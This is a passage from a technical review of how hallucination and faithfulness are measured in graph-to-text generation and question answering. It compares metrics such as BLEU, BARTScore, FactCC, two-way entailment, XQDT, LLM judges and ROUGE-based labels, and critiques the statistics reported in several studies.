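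Researchers still use GenWiki with reference-based metrics alone. Shahane, Sirohi and colleagues (2026), in *Factual and Edit-Sensitive Graph-to-Sequence Generation via Graph-Aware Adaptive Noising*, warn that such scores can stay high when a text omits or invents facts. But on GenWiki they compare outputs only with references, and their system scores 0.469 BLEU, against 0.361 for a much larger T5 model. They counted invented entities only on another dataset, WikiOFGraph. The two systems had almost the same BLEU score there (0.654 and 0.658), but T5 averaged 1.54 entities per text that were not in the graph, while the new system averaged 1.08. Without a similar count for GenWiki, the new system's higher BLEU score on that dataset could come from better descriptions of the graph or from better guesses at the unsupported content in the references.

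### Training on a metric that also judges the result

BARTScore sets the control token and is also one of the metrics used to evaluate the finished system. The model could therefore learn to write text that gets a higher BARTScore, such as common phrases, without becoming more faithful.

The separate results for the two techniques make it possible to check. The table shows how much each version gained over JointGT:

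| Version | BARTScore, House | FactCC, House | BARTScore, GenWiki | FactCC, GenWiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control token alone | +0.118 | +3.44 | +0.031 | +2.04 |
| Contrastive learning alone | +0.438 | +13.51 | −0.010 | +1.54 |
| Full model | +0.440 | +14.08 | +0.117 | +2.91 |

On House, circularity explains very little of the gain in BARTScore. Contrastive learning, which doesn't use BARTScore, accounts for nearly all of it, and adding the control token raises the score by only another 0.002. FactCC, which had no part in the training, shows the same pattern.

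On GenWiki, by contrast, contrastive learning alone slightly lowers BARTScore. The score improves only in the versions trained with BARTScore's own labels, so the gain can't count as independent evidence that the method works. FactCC also rises by two points with the control token, which is some evidence of a real improvement, but the rise is within the margin of error.

The control token's small effect on House is a little surprising, since the token is meant for noisy references. Perhaps the advertisements are all so noisy that the low group isn't much cleaner than the others, or BARTScore may have sorted them more by style than by faithfulness. Checking a few dozen advertisements from each group by hand would help settle this.

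### Counting facts with ChatGPT

BARTScore and FactCC give one number per text and don't identify the unsupported facts. Hashem and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT list the facts in 50 House graphs, decide which of them each text included, and list anything in the text that was missing from the graph or contradicted it. From these counts they computed

Precision = facts shared with the graph / all facts in the text  
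Recall = facts shared with the graph / all facts in the graph  
Hallucination rate = hallucinated facts / all facts in the text

They define "all facts in the text" as the shared facts plus the hallucinated ones, so the hallucination rate is always 100% minus precision and adds no information. Recall does add information, because neither FactCC nor BARTScore's source-to-output direction penalises a text for omitting most of the graph.

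| Text | Precision | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 53.4% | 50.9% | 46.6% |
| JointGT, GAP and GMP | 53.8–63.5% | 41.4–55.6% | 36.6–46.2% |
| Full model | 67.1% | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 73.3% | 88.2% | 26.7% |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 65.5% | 64.4% | 34.6% |

The counts support the main result on House. The new system has higher precision than the three existing ones, and its recall is also higher, so the gain in precision doesn't come from writing less about the house. The advertisements are the least faithful texts by these counts, so their low BARTScore is at least partly due to hallucination. They also leave out about half of each graph, and a system that reports those missing facts doesn't improve its BLEU or ROUGE score by doing so.

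But the counting isn't very accurate. The researchers found that ChatGPT made two or three mistakes per house when deciding which facts a text included. The graph for their example, an apartment in Elwood, has 20 facts, so the new system's lead in recall over the best existing one, 3.3 percentage points, would be less than one fact. The mistakes could still cancel out if they affect every system equally, but that is hard to know with only 50 houses.

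The Elwood example is worse than average. ChatGPT marked 14 of the 20 facts as present in the text, a recall of 70%. At least five of those 14 aren't in the text, including the street address, the nearest school and the name of the estate agency. Correcting these five errors lowers recall to 45%.

Hashem and colleagues also report that ChatGPT made no mistakes in listing hallucinated facts, but the same example contradicts this. ChatGPT wrongly listed the intercom as missing from the graph. It didn't list the Saturday auction announced in the opening, although the graph contains no auction. It also counted the phrase "must see" as a hallucinated fact. Advertising style therefore inflates this measure as well, so the advertisements' hallucination rate of 46.6% is only a rough estimate.

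### Noisy examples in the prompt

The last two rows of the table come from another experiment, in which ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model of 2023) wrote the texts itself. It received a linearised graph and a request for a real-estate advertisement, along with up to three real advertisements as examples. The scores below are for 1,000 houses:

| Text | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BARTScore | FactCC |
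|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples | 1.21 | 11.86 | 12.91 | −2.389 | 71.02 |
| ChatGPT, one example | 1.95 | 12.73 | 15.02 | −2.872 | 76.34 |
| ChatGPT, two examples | 2.06 | 12.67 | 15.58 | −2.937 | 72.02 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 2.25 | 13.31 | 15.76 | −3.036 | 73.88 |
| Full model | 2.68 | 11.21 | 17.10 | −3.246 | 62.84 |

When given no examples, ChatGPT had the lowest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores in the table but the highest BARTScore. It also had the highest precision and recall in the fact counts, so BLEU and ROUGE-L ranked the most faithful texts last.

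The examples made ChatGPT's texts more like the advertisements in bad ways as well as good ones. With three examples, its hallucination rate rose from 26.7% to 34.6%, slightly above the rate for the much smaller model that Hashem's team had trained. Recall fell even more, from 88.2% to 64.4%, so ChatGPT seems to have learned from the advertisements to leave facts out. Similarly, in the XSum experiment, five noisy references in the prompt made a language model's summaries less faithful. ChatGPT both wrote and judged the texts here, but any preference for its own text should affect both rows.

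Hashem and colleagues write that both BARTScore and FactCC fell as they added examples, but in their table FactCC was higher with one, two or three examples than with none. If the fact counts are right, BARTScore moved in the right direction and FactCC didn't. Hallucination may not be the only cause of BARTScore's fall, though, because a text that picks up an estate agent's style becomes less likely given the graph even if all its facts are correct.

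The researchers also counted how often each text included *salient* facts, meaning the ten features that appear most often in the training graphs, such as location and number of bedrooms. The full model had the highest precision, 31.6%, compared with 26.8% for ChatGPT without examples. But this precision is the number of salient facts divided by the number of all facts in the text, so correctly mentioning a minor feature such as an intercom lowers it. ChatGPT included 92.7% of the salient facts in the graphs, and the full model included 77.2%. ChatGPT's lower salient precision therefore comes largely from including more facts that aren't salient.

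## Turning triples into text: tests of metrics that compare output with data

Metrics built for prose can use some of the information in a knowledge graph, but how well depends on the graph's format. On graph data, BARTScore's source-to-output score agreed with human ratings about as well as BLEU did. None of the studies below tested FactCC this way. Methods that turn each fact into a sentence, or that were trained on triples, have done better.

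### One graph in three formats

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, use two facts about a pub as an example. A program could give them to a metric in three ways:

- Raw triples: "Blue Spice | eat_type | pub" and "Blue Spice | area | riverside"
- Cleaned string: "Blue Spice eat type pub Blue Spice area riverside"
- Template sentences: "Blue Spice is a pub. Blue Spice is located in the riverside."

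An entailment classifier is trained on pairs of sentences, so the template sentences suit it best. With raw triples, it has to infer that "eat_type" means the kind of place. Cleaning the triples removes the odd characters but also the boundaries between facts, so the classifier could misread "pub Blue Spice" as a name. FactCC has a further problem with both raw and cleaned triples, because neither contains the kind of sentence it was trained to match with a claim.

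The format should affect BART's likelihoods less for names and values than for the words in between, since BART can copy "Blue Spice" and "pub" from any of the three formats. The template contains "is a pub", which should make an output with that phrase more likely than an equally faithful one that begins "There is a pub called". BARTScores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers used the same format.

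Templates can also introduce errors, because someone has to decide what each relation means. Dušek and Kasner took their WebNLG templates from the training texts, and their template for nationality, "[subject] was [object]", works when the object is "French" but not when it is "United States".

### Raw and cleaned triples

In *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) tested 29 methods on the first two formats. Each method compared the output with the triples, without a reference. For the cleaned format, a program replaced vertical bars, underscores and line-break codes with spaces.

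They used two sets of 100 input-output pairs. One was a sample from WebNLG 2017. The other was new, so no method could have seen it in training, and it had texts from five systems about people and cities. Three people rated each text for how correctly it represented the triples. The table shows the Pearson correlation with their average rating:

| Method | WebNLG, raw | WebNLG, cleaned | New set, raw | New set, cleaned |
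|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 0.127 |
| ROUGE-L (F₁) | 0.305 | 0.338 | 0.223 | 0.356 |
| METEOR | 0.206 | 0.379 | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| BERTScore (F₁) | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.572 | 0.670 |
| SBERT (Euclidean) | 0.507 | 0.582 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| BLEURT | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| Three language models together | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |

SBERT turns each text into a vector and measures the distance between the vectors. BLEURT is a model trained on human ratings of sentence pairs, and researchers normally use it to compare an output with a reference.

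BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR did poorly even without noisy references, so replacing the reference with the source isn't enough to fix a word-matching metric. Word matching can penalize a good description, which often uses different words from the graph's labels, and reward a bad one that contains all the right names but connects them wrongly, as CycleGT's text about Country Dick Montana did.

Cleaning the triples slightly improved most of the conventional metrics, raising the average correlation by about 0.07 on WebNLG and 0.04 on the new set. But it made the language-model judges much worse on WebNLG. Huidrom and colleagues think the judges had been trained on WebNLG and that cleaning hid which inputs and outputs belonged together.

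This explanation fits the new set, where cleaning did little harm, but the study didn't test it directly. The cleaned WebNLG triples must have been readable, since SBERT did better with them. If memory is the cause, the judges' score of 0.635 on raw WebNLG triples partly reflects recognition and overstates how well they would check unfamiliar data.

The best correlations, 0.635 on WebNLG and 0.733 on the new set, are also uncertain because each was computed from only 100 pairs. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.50 to 0.74 and 0.63 to 0.81, respectively. The judges were Command-r-plus, Llama3-70B and Mistral-7B, which are much weaker than current models, so these correlations aren't an upper limit for language models in general.

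Neither FactCC nor BARTScore was among the 29 methods. The results for BERTScore and SBERT show that models pretrained on prose can get a useful signal from triples, so FactCC and BARTScore plausibly can too. But the study doesn't show how strong that signal would be, because a similarity score, a probability of exact wording and a label of "consistent" are different measurements, and a model could be good at one and bad at another.

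### BARTScore against human ratings

*TIGERScore* (2023), which introduces a metric that lists the errors in a text, includes a direct test of BARTScore on data. It uses 2,848 outputs from WebNLG 2020 and, for comparison, 1,600 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings:

| Metric | Compares the output with | Summaries | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|
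| BARTScore, CNN/DailyMail | source | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| BARTScore, CNN/DailyMail | reference | 0.100 | 0.270 |
| BARTScore, paraphrases | source | 0.291 | 0.223 |
| BARTScore, paraphrases | reference | 0.104 | 0.284 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.087 | 0.231 |
| BLEURT | reference | 0.127 | 0.345 |
| TIGERScore-13B | source | 0.313 | 0.364 |

BARTScore works far better with the source than with the reference on summaries, but slightly better with the reference on WebNLG, where the source version is about level with BLEU. This may be partly because BART handles triples less well than articles. WebNLG's references are also unusually good, which helps every metric that uses them, so the result doesn't show that references would work better on WikiBio or House.

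These correlations may not measure faithfulness alone either. WebNLG 2020's judges rated coverage, structure and fluency as well as correctness and relevance, and a source-to-output score can't detect a missing fact.

The study doesn't include FactCC. Hashem and colleagues came closest to validating FactCC on data when they compared it with ChatGPT's fact counts for 50 houses, but those counts contained errors.

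### Do larger models write less faithful text?

Relying on BARTScore alone can lead to doubtful conclusions about systems. In two 2024 studies, Mahapatra and Garain fine-tuned the same 12 language models, from five families, on the same five data-to-text datasets. The first, *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, reports that larger models tend to be less faithful, while the second reports that they are generally more consistent with the facts.

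The first study measured faithfulness with BARTScore, from the linearised data to the output. Comparing the smallest and largest model in each family on each dataset gives 25 pairs. The larger model had a lower BARTScore in 16, a higher one in six and the same one in three. The second study used four other metrics, including AlignScore and a version of SummaC. The larger model scored higher in 90 of the 100 comparisons of this kind.

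BARTScore changed very little. Expressed as a geometric mean probability per token, Llama 2's score fell from 0.106 to 0.105 on WebNLG, and the largest fall in any family was 0.007. Larger models may use wording less like the labels in the data, which would lower the likelihood without adding anything false. The study still advises using models from smaller families where faithfulness is crucial, as in medical reports.

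The second study's metrics seem to have compared the outputs mainly with the references, so the scores could have risen because larger models imitate the references better, including any hallucinations in them.

The human evaluation in the second study is more informative because the annotators compared each text with the source to find incorrect or irrelevant facts. It covered three model families and three datasets, including E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions. The larger model produced fewer faulty texts in seven of nine comparisons. For example, 23% of the smaller T5 model's texts on E2E were faulty, compared with 15% of the larger model's.

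This is only modest evidence in favour of larger models, because with 20 texts for each model and dataset, some differences amount to less than one text. The percentages also don't quite fit the description, since a majority vote on 20 texts can only give multiples of 5%.

The two studies also generated text differently. The first searched for the most probable output, while the second sampled words at random from the more likely options. Sampling probably exposes more of a weak model's mistakes, so both results could be right. Still, BARTScore's small declines are weak evidence that larger models hallucinate more.

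### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner's metric uses an entailment model without further training. The model is a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and it labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. First, templates turn each triple into a sentence. Then the metric checks for two kinds of error:

1. To find omissions, it asks whether the output entails each fact separately.
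2. To find hallucinations, it asks whether all the facts together entail the output.

A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three labels. In one example, the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| First text | Does it entail this? | Probability of entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | omission |
| Output | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | fact included |
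| Both facts | Output | 0.11 | hallucination |

The data doesn't mention children, so the correct label in the last row is "neutral". The model gave contradiction a probability of 0.72, perhaps because it associates pubs with adults. This mistake doesn't affect the result, since the metric rejects both neutral and contradictory texts. The metric therefore has a direct way to reject extrinsic hallucinations, which FactCC's training data lacked.

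If the output were just "Blue Spice is a pub," it should pass the check for hallucinations because the facts entail it. Only the reverse check, whether the output entails the facts, would show that the location is missing. FactCC and BARTScore's source → output direction also fail to detect omissions, so a system can protect its score by leaving out facts it might get wrong.

Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) found in *XQDT* that, on E2E, entailment from the data to the output had a Pearson correlation of only 0.111 with people's quality ratings of single texts. Entailment from the output to the data, which detects omissions, had a correlation of 0.532. Because the ratings cover overall quality, the low correlation doesn't show that data-to-output entailment is bad at finding hallucinations, but it clearly can't replace a measure of coverage.

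Omissions aren't always errors, though. Dušek and Kasner recommend checking both directions only if the system should express every fact it receives. A one-sentence biography based on a large WikiBio table has to leave some facts out.

### How accurate the two-way check is

The table shows how often the metric correctly classified a text as good or faulty, with a separate template for each relation and with one universal template ("The eat_type of Blue Spice is pub"):

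| Test | Separate templates | Universal template |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, crowd ratings | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| E2E, rule-based checking script | 93.3% | 87.4% |
| E2E system outputs, expert labels | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| E2E human-written texts, expert labels | 70.0% | 64.0% |

Good templates made a large difference on E2E, where the researchers wrote eight by hand. With these templates, 83.7% of the metric's warnings on system outputs were correct, compared with 35.9% for the universal template. On WebNLG, the separate templates hardly helped, probably because many of those taken from the training texts were poor.

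The reported accuracy on WebNLG probably understates the metric's true accuracy. Dušek and Kasner rechecked 100 cases in which the metric disagreed with the crowd and found that the metric was right in 42. The crowd had often marked down accurate texts for bad grammar. If that share holds for all disagreements, and the metric was right whenever it agreed with the crowd, its true accuracy is about 87%.

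The metric's Spearman correlation with WebNLG's human ratings was about 0.63, between BLEU's 0.59 and METEOR's 0.73. It used no references, but good references were clearly still useful.

The metric misjudged three in ten human-written texts, which is a reason for caution when using it to measure noise in references. People describe restaurants in more varied ways than systems do. The metric also rejected reasonable interpretations, such as "cheap" for a price of less than £20.

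### Questions about the data

Data-QuestEval, Rebuffel and colleagues' question-answering metric, also works in both directions. It generates questions from the data and tries to answer them from the output, then does the reverse. It compares answers using BERTScore, so a correct answer counts even if the wording differs.

The metric needs models that generate and answer questions about tables. To train them, the researchers used an ordinary text model to generate questions from each reference, then paired the questions with the reference's source table. They converted the tables to text as input for T5.

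The metric's Pearson correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.735 on WebNLG and 0.182 on WikiBio when it compared output with the data, and 0.710 and 0.152 when it compared output with the reference. Using the data was slightly better even on WebNLG, but the correlation was still weak on WikiBio, which has larger tables.

Noisy references could also affect training. If a reference mentions the band Silkworm and the table doesn't, the program can create a question whose answer isn't in the table. Rebuffel and colleagues didn't test how much harm this does. A version trained on E2E did no better on WikiBio (0.158), so avoiding WikiBio's references didn't solve the problem. However, E2E's restaurant data is also very different from biographies.

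### Labelling each fact

XQDT, published in August 2026, lists the errors instead of giving only a score. A fine-tuned language model reads the triples and the text and labels each triple in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted. It also writes out any extra facts in the text as new triples. From these labels it calculates

Precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect)  
Recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect)

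In the paper's example, the data gives five facts about Marie Curie, including that she was born in Warsaw and died in 1934. The text puts her birth in Krakow, leaves out the year of her death, and adds that she moved to Paris and married Pierre Curie. It gives the other three facts correctly. Precision is 3/6, or 0.50, and recall is 3/5, or 0.60. The additions are true, but they lower precision because the data doesn't support them.

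Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC on text that a program had corrupted. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also trained XQDT on synthetic errors, but their program made most of them by changing the data instead of the text. When it removes a triple, the matching phrase in the text becomes an extra fact, much like a detail in a noisy reference. XQDT therefore learns from fluent examples of extrinsic hallucinations. The researchers checked 180 of XQDT's synthetic examples by hand and found that the intended error was valid in 169, but 26 of the 180 also contained an unlabeled error.

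Extra facts were still the hardest to find. On synthetic WebNLG errors, the version based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had an F₁ of 79.2 for extra facts and about 97 for omitted and incorrect ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which received only instructions, scored 18.0 for extra facts. This test required the exact subject, relation and object, so GPT-5.1 could find an error but lose credit for naming the relation differently.

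Human ratings are a fairer comparison. The table shows Spearman correlations with two sets of WebNLG ratings, calculated on single texts. In the first set, people scored precision and recall directly. For the second, the researchers derived precision from ratings of correctness and relevance, and recall from ratings of coverage.

| Method | Precision, direct | Recall, direct | Precision, derived | Recall, derived |
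|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-QuestEval | 0.612 | 0.583 | 0.562 | 0.566 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.734 | 0.732 | 0.624 | 0.621 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.809 | 0.768 | 0.619 | 0.623 |
| XQDT (Qwen3-8B) | 0.886 | 0.889 | 0.632 | 0.641 |
| XQDT (Qwen3-14B) | 0.602 | 0.648 | 0.605 | 0.627 |

XQDT's 8-billion-parameter version has a clear lead on the first set and almost none on the second. Its lead on the first set is overstated because it was picked as the best of 11 versions after they were scored on that set. The larger Qwen model did slightly better on synthetic errors but much worse on the direct human scores. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned patterns specific to the synthetic errors, which resembles FactCC's problem with real summaries.

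On E2E, two-way entailment was better than XQDT at detecting additions, with an F₁ of 31.8 compared with at most 24.1. Both methods scored low, partly because the crowd workers who labelled the texts barely agreed on which ones contained additions (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement).

The researchers also tested XQDT on KELM, a large set of texts that a language model generated from Wikidata triples. Three annotators from the team checked its output for 60 pairs. The Qwen3-8B version had an F₁ of 68.9 and GPT-5.1 had 68.1, a difference well within the margin of error.

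About three-quarters of that version's mistakes on KELM were false alarms. XQDT was trained on texts that stay close to the wording of the triples, so it tends to reject looser descriptions. For instance, it marked "Rosewood is located in the Division of Farrer, New South Wales" as incorrect when the relation in the data was "located in the administrative territorial entity".

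## When the references are clean: recent language models on WebNLG, DART and question answering

Clean references only partly fix the problems with BLEU and ROUGE. On WebNLG, where the references contain almost nothing that isn't in the graphs, BLEU still ranks a fine-tuned model above newer models that contradict the graph less often and omit fewer facts. In question answering, where the references are short and correct, ROUGE marks many correct answers as hallucinations.

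### Fine-tuned and prompted models

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) compares six systems on WebNLG 2017, WebNLG 2020 and DART, a larger dataset that combines WebNLG 2017 with restaurant descriptions and facts from tables. It uses these datasets because their texts match the graphs closely, while other datasets are much noisier. The spot check of EventNarrative found nearly everything from the graphs in the texts, but the paper cites a later count that found an average of 0.69 entities and 0.70 relations per text that were missing from the graph.

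The researchers fine-tuned two of the systems, T5-large and the newer T5-Gemma2. They gave the other four only instructions and three training examples with similar graphs. These four were GPT-5 mini (OpenAI), Gemma 4 (Google), Granite 4.2 (IBM) and Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia).

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judged the outputs against the graph without seeing a reference. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the graph supports every fact, whether all names and values are correct, and whether all relations are correct. The faithfulness score is the share of "yes" answers. For coverage, the judges checked each triple separately. The table shows the results on WebNLG 2017, with DeepSeek's scores in the last two columns:

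| System | BLEU | METEOR | BARTScore | PARENT | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 58.57 | 0.776 | −0.962 | 0.693 | 0.878 | 0.956 |
| T5-Gemma2 | 55.43 | 0.765 | −1.095 | 0.652 | 0.840 | 0.954 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55.51 | 0.771 | −1.019 | 0.669 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Gemma 4 | 53.74 | 0.776 | −1.035 | 0.667 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Granite 4.2 | 52.86 | 0.770 | −1.082 | 0.664 | 0.943 | 0.989 |
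| GPT-5 mini | 51.94 | 0.761 | −1.117 | 0.649 | 0.956 | 0.992 |

BARTScore compares the outputs with the references here, as BLEU and METEOR do, so these results don't test its source → output direction. T5-large is first or tied for first on all four metrics that use references, but fifth on faithfulness. GPT-5 mini is last on all four but second on faithfulness. T5-large is first even on PARENT, which uses the graph and had followed human ratings on WebNLG better than BLEU did.

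DART shows the same pattern. T5-large leads GPT-5 mini on BLEU (47.87 to 41.80) and trails it on faithfulness (0.860 to 0.971). But on WebNLG 2020, Gemma 4 is first on both, with a BLEU score of 54.85 to T5-large's 54.23. Across the six systems, the Spearman correlation between BLEU and DeepSeek's faithfulness score is −0.49 on WebNLG 2017 and 0.60 on WebNLG 2020. With only six systems, neither correlation is strong evidence, but BLEU doesn't always favor the less faithful systems.

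T5-large most likely leads because fine-tuning taught it the wording of the references. Prompted models used to be much further behind. In a 2023 study that Priyanka and colleagues cite, GPT-3 scored only 20.36 BLEU on WebNLG 2017.

### Agreement on single outputs

On single WebNLG 2017 texts, the reference-based metrics had Spearman correlations of 0.62 to 0.92 with each other but only 0.06 to 0.36 with DeepSeek's faithfulness score. Some of this gap is arithmetic. The judge gave most texts full marks, and a metric can't match a ranking that consists mainly of ties. If a share p of the texts fails, the highest possible correlation is about

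√(3 × p × (1 − p))

DeepSeek judged 4.5% of Gemma 4's texts as failing, so even a metric that ranked every failing text below all the others would only reach a correlation of 0.36. For T5-large, with 17.5% failing, the limit is 0.66. The low correlations are therefore stronger evidence against the metrics for T5-large than for Gemma 4.

The study also tried GPTScore, which measures how likely a text is given the graph, much like BARTScore's source-to-output direction but with DeepSeek as the scoring model. The results were inconclusive. The correct sentence "Bananaman was broadcast by the BBC" scored −3.70, lower than the −1.51 for a description of the dish asam pedas that left out one of its four triples. The study didn't include FactCC.

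### The elaborations that the judges missed

To check the judges, one of the researchers annotated the outputs of T5-large and Nemotron for the same 110 graphs, and a second settled the disputed cases. The table shows how many of the 110 texts had each kind of error:

| Error | T5-large | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Any faithfulness error | 14 | 9 |
| Contradiction, or corrupted name or value | 10 | 0 |
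| Unsupported elaboration | 3 | 9 |
| At least one triple omitted | 11 | 1 |

The paper doesn't explain the remaining T5-large failure. An unsupported elaboration is an extrinsic hallucination because it is a plausible detail that the graph doesn't state.

The judges caught most of the contradictions and corrupted names, with DeepSeek finding all ten and GLM eight. They also found most of the omissions and named the same missing triples as the annotator. But they flagged only one of the twelve elaborations, even though their instructions gave the example of a text stating that a novel was published in English when the graph gave only its country. On the full dataset, they did catch some texts that made a relation more specific, such as "official language" for "language".

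Elaborations may be harder to find because the graph doesn't list them. A judge can check for an omission by looking for one triple in the text, but to find an elaboration it has to pick out every claim in the text and look for each in the graph. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on synthetic errors. GPT-5.1, which did poorly on extra facts, had an F₁ of 81.7 for omitted facts and 78.1 for incorrect ones.

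This weakens the claim that prompted models are more faithful overall. On all 1,862 graphs, DeepSeek found a faithfulness error in 17.5% of T5-large's texts and 8.5% of Nemotron's. But DeepSeek counts the errors typical of T5-large and misses most of those typical of Nemotron. The human count is 14 to 9, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The evidence supports the narrower claim that Nemotron makes fewer contradictions, corrupts fewer names and omits fewer facts.

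DeepSeek's estimate of Nemotron's error rate can also look accurate even when its verdicts on individual texts are inaccurate. DeepSeek flagged six of the 110 texts and the researchers flagged nine, but only one text was on both lists.

Whether an elaboration is as bad as a contradiction depends on how the text will be used. Writing that a footballer "plays for" a team, when the graph only gives it as his club, is often true and harmless, whereas a corrupted name rarely is.

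The human check covered only one of the four prompted models and about 6% of the graphs. The second researcher could see the judges' explanations when settling disputes, which may have biased the final labels towards the judges' verdicts. Errors that both the annotator and the judges missed were never counted, so the judges' true detection rates are probably lower than reported. The judges may also have seen WebNLG in training, which Huidrom and colleagues suspected of their own judges.

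The graphs in these benchmarks are also small, with no more than seven triples each, so the results may not carry over to long reports. DeepSeek's failure rate for T5-large rose from 8% on graphs of one or two triples to 26% on graphs of four or more, and Nemotron's rose from about 5% to 12%. Priyanka and colleagues expect elaborations to become more common in long reports.

### A larger gap in another human check

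*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025) provides stronger evidence for prompted models. Six experts checked the outputs of three systems for 100 WebNLG inputs. One system was a rule-based Python program that GPT-4.1 wrote.

| System | BLEU | METEOR | Major hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 0.435 | 0.679 | 40% | 25% |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 0.362 | 0.689 | 5% | 6% |
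| Rule-based program | 0.393 | 0.707 | 0% | 6% |

Any fact that the data didn't support counted as a major hallucination here, so elaborations should be included. The gap between 40% and 5% is too large to be chance. But BART did much worse than T5-large did in the other study, so the gap may be due more to a weak BART model than to a general problem with fine-tuning.

BLEU ranked BART first overall, although BART hallucinated the most of the three systems. METEOR ranked the systems correctly, from the fewest hallucinations to the most, as counted by experts. BLEU gave the same order on topics outside the training data, where the program scored 0.362, Llama 0.333 and BART 0.305. BART's overall lead therefore came from familiar topics, where it had probably learned how the references were worded. With only three systems, a metric has a one-in-six chance of getting the order right by luck.

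### How ROUGE labels correct answers as hallucinations

Open-domain question answering has no source document. The model answers from what it learned in training, so a hallucination here usually means a false answer, which is an error of factuality. The reference is a short correct answer.

Researchers use these datasets to test hallucination detectors, which try to spot false answers from signals such as the model's uncertainty. The tests require a label for every answer, and researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F₁ with the reference is below 0.3. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) examine this rule in *The Illusion of Progress*.

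In their first example, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model's answer is a 12-word sentence naming Jane Austen and giving 1813 as the year of publication. Only one word matches, so F₁ is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule classifies the answer as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, the rule rejects every answer longer than five words, however accurate it is. But it accepts "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", because half the words match and F₁ is 0.5.

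Three people checked 200 of the answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to questions from Google searches. Only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 73.6% for GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. Both methods caught 95.7% of the wrong answers. (One passage in the paper credits ROUGE with high precision, but its table shows the opposite.)

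The sample exaggerates ROUGE's problem because the researchers selected it for cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Across all of Mistral's answers on three datasets, ROUGE's precision against the judge's labels was 62.9%, which is better but still poor for a metric meant to provide the correct labels.

The choice of label also changes how good the model appears. Mistral answered 7.8% of the search questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt made Mistral's answers more like the references but no more accurate, so the ROUGE figure rose to 20.9% while the judge's fell slightly to 35.8%.

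### Answer length and the ranking of detectors

Better labels also changed which detector looked best. The table shows ROC AUC for Mistral's answers to the search questions, without examples in the prompt:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

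Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. The other two detectors use the model's internal representations. Counting the words in the answer beats every detector when the labels come from ROUGE. Semantic entropy ranks last with those labels but first with the judge's labels.

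Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity's score as a detector fell by 45.9%, but they divide the drop by the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%. For answers from Llama 3.1, however, the score of one entropy-based detector rose from 0.521 to 0.605.

Length is somewhat useful for detecting wrong answers, which tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. But ROUGE labels exaggerate how useful it is. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the ROC AUC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the answers contained the same facts.

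Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why this bias is worse than ordinary label errors. Errors unrelated to a detector's scores pull its ROC AUC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any detector. But if the labels and the detector's scores both depend on length, the detector gets credit for predicting the labelling mistakes.

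They compared several kinds of labels with human judgments of 450 answers. Language-model judges and AlignScore agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts any answer that contains the full reference in order. That rule would accept the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice*, so much of the problem comes from F₁, which penalises extra words. But recall is easy to exploit, because a model can list several answers to raise the chance of including the right one.

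### References that are correct but incomplete

An answer can be true and still contain something that the reference lacks. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how much this matters with 900 answers from three small models. One person labelled all of them for factual correctness, using outside sources where necessary. A second labelled 300, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa was 0.81). The table shows the average agreement of automatic labels with the first person's:

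| Source of the labels | Kappa |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.43 |
| BARTScore, answer → reference | 0.41 |
| METEOR | 0.41 |
| BARTScore, reference → answer | 0.34 |
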